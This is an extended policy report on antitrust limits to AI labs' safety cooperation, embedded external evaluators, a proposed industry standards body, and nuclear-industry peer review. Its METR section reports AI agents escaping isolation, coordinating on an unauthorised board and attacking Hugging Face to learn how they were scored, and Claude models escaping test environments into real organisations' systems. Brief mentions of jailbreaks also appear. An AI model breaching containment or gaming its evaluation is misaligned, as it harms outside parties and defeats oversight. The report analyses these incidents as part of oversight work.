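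### What is always illegal, and what courts weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets, and bare agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means the plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm and the defendant can't justify them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

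In 2026 the American law firm Holland & Knight applied these rules to "pacing agreements", in which frontier labs would jointly slow the development of more capable models. It warned that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output, and that the outcome would depend on which of the two methods the court used. This is advice to clients, which tends to emphasize risks, but the firm's summary of the basic rules is conventional.

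A safety reason offers only limited legal protection for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably stops the authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

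David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Under that doctrine, rivals may agree to a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs.

Rivals can also break competition law by exchanging information, even if they never agree to limit competition. Courts usually judge an exchange by its effects. An exchange is riskier when there are few competitors and the information is recent, private and about future plans. A plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of an unspoken agreement.

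Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend a restriction by showing that it is indispensable to technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and that enough competition remains.

Carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. Labs that share a safety test could face the same problem if they also agree not to test more thoroughly than it requires.

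### From a jailbreak warning to a joint delay

Sharing a jailbreak carries the least competition-law risk. The "fix this code" prompts that got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards contained nothing about Anthropic's prices or plans, and any lab could have used them to make its own model safer. The risk depends on whether the sender adds commercial information, such as how long the developer will keep its model offline, and whether each recipient decides for itself how to respond. For example, labs can probably teach one another to recognise distillation, but an agreement to refuse service to the same list of companies would look more like a boycott.

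Running safety tests on a rival's model is usually defensible too. When the model is already on sale, as in the 2025 exchange, the tester learns little that a paying customer couldn't. With an unreleased model, the tester also learns about abilities the developer hasn't announced. A court would probably consider whether the test required that information, who at the testing company received it, and whether the developer remained free to launch the model regardless of the result.

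Labs would also have to be careful about how they treat companies outside the scheme. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its product after tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their cloud services. If they jointly dropped a model because rival reviewers had failed it, its developer could make a similar complaint. Published criteria and a right of appeal would strengthen the labs' position.

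Learning a release date from the test is riskier. Under Musk's July plan, as many as seven rivals would learn from a request to test a model that a launch was probably a week or two away. A lab doesn't break section 1 just by learning this. But if it then postponed its own launch, a plaintiff could argue that the two labs had an understanding. The important facts would be how early and how precise the information was, and whether the testers passed it to the people who plan launches. A neutral organisation could schedule the tests at fixed times of year so that a test revealed less about the launch date.

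An agreement between labs that none of them will release a model until a problem is fixed carries the greatest legal risk, because it directly limits what customers can buy. If OpenAI postpones its own model after Google reports a fault, it is acting alone. But if Google also promises to hold back its next model so that OpenAI doesn't fall behind, the two companies have agreed to limit output. Their best defence would be that the delay covered only models with the fault, ended as soon as there was a fix, and was the only practical way to prevent serious harm.

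The way labs describe an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight expects a court to see a promise to slow down together very differently from joint safety research in which each lab keeps its own timetable. Similarly, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic he thinks the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about shared safety protocols that happened to delay some releases.

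Musk's July plan avoids part of this problem because rivals would take their warnings to the government, which would then restrict the release. A government order is not an agreement between labs. American courts also generally protect companies that petition the government, even if they hope to hurt a competitor, but a lab that knowingly made a false report might lose this protection.

### Existing protections and their gaps

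In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a policy statement on companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. They said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

According to Mondaq's legal briefing *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, this reasoning extends fairly easily to model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not to release timing or the pace of development. The statement also covers only the two agencies' intentions, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the statement persuasive.

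The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection because it is a statute. Under it, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging technical details of cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. This may cover details of a jailbreak that turns a model into a hacking tool, but probably not one that gets a model to explain nerve agents, because that is not a threat to a computer system.

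The 2015 act was still in force at the start of December 2026, but Congress had extended it only through December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035. At the start of November, the Senate had not started debating the bill.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and if the venture notifies the two federal antitrust agencies, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not the usual triple damages. Labs that built test harnesses together could reasonably claim this protection. But the act excludes most agreements about marketing and distribution, so it would not cover a shared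 launch calendar or a joint delay of releases.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection but requires much more government supervision. The president must initiate the agreement, and the attorney general must find that national defence requires it and that nothing less restrictive would work. Donald Trump has used Section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

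Labs with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The process would suit peer evaluation because the labs could set out in advance who tests which model, who sees the results and who decides on the launch. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit, and the department can later change its position.

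### Do labs need an exemption?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said on September 15, 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate its current safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, which carries Bloomberg's report of the briefing. Three days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written in an essay calling for slower development that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

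Lehane and Holland & Knight may both be right, because they were discussing different things. Companies can share a jailbreak without a waiver, but that doesn't make a joint delay legal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appear to be about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow or stop development. Outsiders can't check Lehane's legal conclusion without knowing what the companies discussed.

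Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) and Google on September 18, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

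The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Lehane's account of the safety talks as confirmation that they went ahead. It doesn't claim that their safety concerns are fake. The case may well fail, since several executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. But it shows how a plaintiff could use ordinary safety meetings as evidence of a wider deal, and gives companies a reason to be careful about asking for permission.

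An article in Just Security calls antitrust fears "a central factor" deterring AI developers from working together on these risks. There is some evidence for this: uncertainty about the rules reportedly limited what the Frontier Model Forum's members shared about distillation. However, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on September 17 that no frontier lab had asked his office for a meeting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached federal regulators about a broad exemption, which may mean they went to the FTC instead.

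### The agencies' response

In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team talked about information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment specifically on the labs' joint work against distillation.

In September, Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He promised a meeting to any frontier lab that wanted one.

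FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was less welcoming. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers. He said he was speaking for himself, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law in the Biden administration, are also sceptical. Kanter said that legitimate safety collaboration doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't forbid it, and Khan said that existing laws cover dangerous products.

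Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and began a public inquiry into replacements in February 2026, but had not issued any by the summer, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The old guidelines had a safe harbour for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%. The leading labs' combined share would probably exceed that, so restoring the safe harbour might not help them.

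On December 3, the Justice Department issued a nine-page memo on how companies use AI. In *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, Smalley (2026) describes the memo as being about companies' internal controls and prosecutions for misuse, not coordination between labs.

Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce quoted in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One recommended answering requests for business review letters quickly and noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

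### The Schiff–Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption from competition law in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and "assistance", which includes software, data and staff, to evaluate or test for certain serious AI risks, such as weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by foreign adversaries. Peer evaluation would probably qualify if it were limited to the risks the bill covers, but a test for flattery like Anthropic's in 2025 would not.

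The bill would even allow labs to agree to delay releasing their models. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why several models were late.

The exemption would give labs a defence in court but would not prevent lawsuits. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. A lab that received information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for anything else. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

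| Act | How courts would probably judge it now | Main protection now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a jailbreak | By its effects | 2014 statement, perhaps the 2015 act | Exempt if it concerns a listed risk |
| Testing a rival's model | By its effects | Business review letter, perhaps the research act | Exempt for tests of listed risks |
| Learning a release date | By its effects, or as evidence of an agreement | Keeping the date from launch planners | Exempt only if the security work needs it |
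| Agreeing to delay releases | Possibly illegal *per se* | None specific | Exempt after written notice |

The sponsors expect companies to use the exemption through bodies such as CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum, and Google has endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Like the Forum's work against distillation, the bill fits Musk's proposal poorly, because one of its main aims is to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

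It is unclear how far the bill has got. Bloomberg's unnamed source said in September that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported only an attempt to add it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

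## Two alternatives: independent evaluators inside labs and a joint standards body

A tester that sells no AI models can't use what it learns from a lab's unreleased model to improve a product of its own. This removes most of the competition-law risk of peer evaluation and some of the worry about copying. Labs pursued two versions of independent testing in autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and reportedly began planning a joint standards body with Google.

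### Amodei's call for embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of third-party evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help to overcome legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

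Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. A rival that can only query the finished model can't do most of this.

He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that a lab can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

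Anthropic committed to this first step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to make the others follow. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), gives some idea of what outsiders can learn from a lab's internal records. The break-in came out of an OpenAI test involving about 1,200 AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board and that about 700 joined the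 attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could detect an intruder in its own systems, but from there it could not have counted the agents or followed their discussions. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), even OpenAI found only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents had likely carried it out.

METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Locking away the answer key may therefore not be enough, because agents trying to learn how they will be scored may target any system that might contain that information.

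The case supports Hobbhahn's objection to testing models only just before launch, but it doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack, because METR came in only afterward. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the model and just as much on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

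METR has proposed a general method for investigating such incidents. Investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By October, METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, where Claude models had got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations.

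Outsiders who examine one incident may still miss most of what goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet. An evaluator with ongoing access could look for such incidents without waiting for a victim to report one.

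### The evaluators' conditions

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a public letter on how embedding should work. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five:

1. **Independence.** Labs should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control.
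2. **Different viewpoints.** Each lab should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the lab's board. Labs should have a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
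4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators should not face lawsuits or lose their funding because they reached an unflattering conclusion.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce, SecureBio and other organisations that would do the evaluating, so they benefit from generous access. But the conditions would also restrict evaluators, who would have to give up other significant business with any lab they wanted to assess.

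### What the labs have done since

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This choice conflicted with the letter's first condition. Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025.

Publication was harder to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic and OpenAI were still resisting this on October 5, according to The Indian Express. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

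A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have desks and laptops at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

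METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a system with three levels. Evaluators in the middle level see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. At the lowest level, SecureBio and others do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Their reports may contain the most mistakes during this period, but readers also know the least about their independence then.

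OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

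Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* disclose many of the pilots' terms. The table compares these with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
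| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and transcripts |
| Main gaps | Customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Free contact with staff | Anything beyond the agreed access, unless OpenAI approves it |
| Publication | No veto, redactions in narrow categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

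Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

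Apollo can't publish even what approved staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can still tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was one of the evaluators' main jobs in Amodei's plan. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example, and OpenAI acknowledged that the scope it agreed was narrower than METR's proposal.

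Three former OpenAI researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report also saw the programme as a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside safety collaborators. The dismissals, justified or not, may make current employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

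The restriction on Transluce matters most for unreleased models. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not see those results. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the team that built the model would at least learn of any dangers found, though Transluce itself cannot stop a launch.

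In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI had made roughly the same promise in September, but METR's terms at Anthropic differed from the terms OpenAI offered, which is a good argument for his proposal.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Embedded evaluators can check whether a lab keeps its promises, but each lab still decides what to promise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that labs should voluntarily set common standards while legislatures worked on laws, and that embedded evaluators would make this easier.

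The body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July would write such standards. He wanted the United States to lead it and suggested modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who confirmed the safety talks with Google and Anthropic in mid-September, also called on the government to set up formal standards and a regulator.

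On September 24, The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), SAFA would turn the labs' existing safety promises into specific standards and set rules for reporting incidents. It would also support third-party testing before release and decide who is qualified to audit models and labs.

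Accounts differ on why the government dropped out. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. Both accounts could be right. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

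The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work for the government, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. A second testing body could add staff and computing power, but labs could also have a reason to prefer it over CAISI because they would be paying for it.

The group also had to decide who could join and which models would count as frontier. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but either appointment would create a conflict of interest, since SAFA would set standards for auditors like METR and labs like OpenAI. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

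There has been little public news of SAFA since September. In early December it was still unclear whether the three companies had chosen a chief executive or would meet their launch target.

### How FINRA works, and what SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private non-profit that gets much of its money from fees from the brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules for them, sets exams for brokers, inspects the firms and punishes violations with fines, suspensions or expulsion. A firm that disagrees with a punishment can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal court. Amazon and Anthropic had no such process for their dispute over the Fable jailbreak.

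FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The same law puts the SEC in charge of FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also change the rules itself and overturn punishments that FINRA imposes.

In 2024, a US federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not use so much power without government review.

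As reported in September, SAFA would have neither the statute nor the supervisor. A lab expelled for releasing a dangerous model could keep selling the model. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

SAFA might still have some influence if customers or insurers insisted on its approval. Cloud companies could also refuse to host models that failed its tests, but agreeing to do so together would risk the kind of boycott claim the heater manufacturer made in *Radiant Burners*. SAFA would be in a stronger legal position if it published its criteria, heard appeals and let each cloud company decide for itself.

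### Objections to a joint body

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He thinks each company should be responsible for its own products and that no public or private body should control AI. His position has some appeal, because a company with full responsibility has a reason to test carefully, and using several approaches may reveal more than using a single standard. But Hugging Face was attacked during an internal OpenAI test and had no say in how that test was run. A common standard could protect such outsiders by requiring all labs to contain their models properly.

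Huang has questioned new AI regulation more generally. Nvidia profits when labs build faster, though he could still be right about the harm badly designed rules do. If opposition from him and Zuckerberg stalled the federal plan, it may have led to a body with less public supervision rather than to fewer rules. Meta and Nvidia later signed a White House accord that commits them to outside audits.

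Developers of open models worry more specifically that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, with three large competitors writing standards that smaller companies can't afford to meet. According to 李, Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations but could come under the standards if their models became capable enough.

A threshold based on capability would spare most small developers. It should not exempt open models that are as capable as closed ones, since their release is permanent. But SAFA would choose the threshold and the tests, so its founders could set them to suit their own models. FINRA deals with a similar problem by reserving board seats for small firms and for people from outside the industry. SAFA could reserve seats for open-model developers.

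Others doubt that the industry should police itself at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, according to Stan. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA's founders could address this concern by giving SAFA powers the Forum lacks, such as the right to inspect members and publish the results.

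### How both designs compare with review by rivals

The table compares Musk's proposal with the two alternatives. The entries for SAFA are partly guesses, because its founders have settled so little.

| | Rival labs | Embedded evaluators | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Most staff and computing power | Specialists who can see how the lab works | Depends on whom it hires or certifies |
| Conflict of interest | Gain from delaying a competitor | Need the lab's permission to stay | Members gain from lenient rules |
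| Secrecy | A competitor sees the model | Evaluators see more, but sell no competing model | Could publish standards and keep test results private |
| Funding | Each lab pays for its own reviews | Donations or the lab itself | Probably members' fees |

Rival labs have more equipment and staff than independent evaluators. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier lab, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He may be biased, since his company sells security services, but the workload supports his claim. If six people each read one of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack per minute, they would need about five weeks to finish. They would have to use AI systems for much of the reading, as METR did with GPT-5's reasoning.

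But embedded evaluators have far more time than outside testers usually get. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, while its new pilot provides 24 person-months. Embedded evaluators can also search the training records for the reason a model behaved in a certain way, whereas a rival with only API access would have to guess.

Evaluators chosen by a lab also have a conflict of interest, since they may understate faults to keep their access, whereas rivals may exaggerate faults to delay a launch. Goodfire is in an unusually awkward position because a lab may still want to buy it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests some independence but does not remove doubts about the company.

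Evaluators could also carry secrets from one lab to another. One proposal was to have lab employees watch embedded teams, which might stop leaks but would discourage staff from speaking freely. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two labs at once. That would be a serious loss because so few organisations have the skills, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR instead keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic also withholds most details of its models' architecture because of the risk of leaks.

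A standards body could help the evaluators most with funding. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but donations may not pay for large teams at every lab. Direct payment from the labs creates the problem that Accenture has. SAFA could collect fees from all the labs and assign evaluators itself, as Miles Brundage has suggested for paid audits, so that no evaluator depended on the lab it was examining. However, labs would have to keep paying after a bad report, and they could leave unless a law like the one behind FINRA prevented it.

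## Peer review in nuclear power and self-rating in film

Every American utility that runs a nuclear plant lets staff from other utilities inspect it, although no law requires this. The inspections are done through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the industry founded in December 1979, about nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission on the accident had told the industry to police its own standards as well as follow strict government ones. INPO is probably the closest thing to a long-running trial of peer evaluation in a dangerous industry.

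### How an INPO evaluation works

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the US commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's method in detail because the commission wanted to know whether oil companies could copy it. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

An evaluation team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO staff and a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest are peer evaluators, who join for one evaluation and can't work for the utility under review.

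The evaluation takes five to six weeks. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watches people work and tests the operators in a simulator. It then takes a week to write its report and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president. If all 20 people worked throughout, the evaluation would take 100 to 120 person-weeks, about as much work as Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI.

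The format has since changed. USA Communications (2019), an industry newsletter, described a trial at the Prairie Island plant in which the full team spent one week on site and a smaller group came back two weeks later to check the findings.

INPO tells utilities what it expects of them but has kept some of its methods secret. According to an old description in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, only INPO's evaluators could use its "How To's", which were detailed instructions on what to look for (NRC). AI testers keep their prompts secret for much the same reason.

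INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50% got a 2, and the rest got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. It doesn't publish the grades, and it removes a plant's name before sharing lessons from it with the rest of the industry.

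Staff from other utilities contribute their experience, but INPO decides the grade. Musk's proposal has nobody in that role. Doing this well is also expensive. INPO matched industry salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, almost $1 million per reactor and 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

### Why utilities listen to INPO

Chief executives take the grades seriously partly because their peers hear them. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The same executives run INPO. Its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. They can pressure a colleague whose plant is doing badly and lend him staff.

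Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO and remain members. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would risk losing its cover. No utility had ever left INPO when the oil-spill commission reported.

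The NRC also inspects the plants itself and can shut them down. INPO meets with the agency four times a year to discuss trends, and it tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants.

According to the commission's chapter, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. But Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by Philadelphia Electric, kept running after it got a 5 following its evaluation in December 1985.

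### The Peach Bottom case

INPO's reports are normally secret, but many of those on Peach Bottom are public. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a 12-page letter with 17 attachments to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC on the company's behalf. The copy in the NRC's files has a stamp that refers to a freedom of information request.

According to Pate's letter, INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. A year later, its evaluators recorded 431 deficiencies and gave the plant the lowest grade. Only three of the 44 other plants INPO had evaluated in the meantime had received that grade.

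Philadelphia Electric's managers challenged the findings at the closing meeting and won the argument on four or five. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that even if INPO dropped a fifth of the 431 findings, the plant would still have significantly more than most plants. Everett replied that his staff had raised their objections to help INPO improve its inspections, and he accepted that the plant's management needed significant improvement.

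When a small INPO team returned in April 1986, it saw a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, so that his legs buckled. Two supervisors watched and did not reprimand the adviser. That autumn, INPO found enough improvement to raise the grade to 4.

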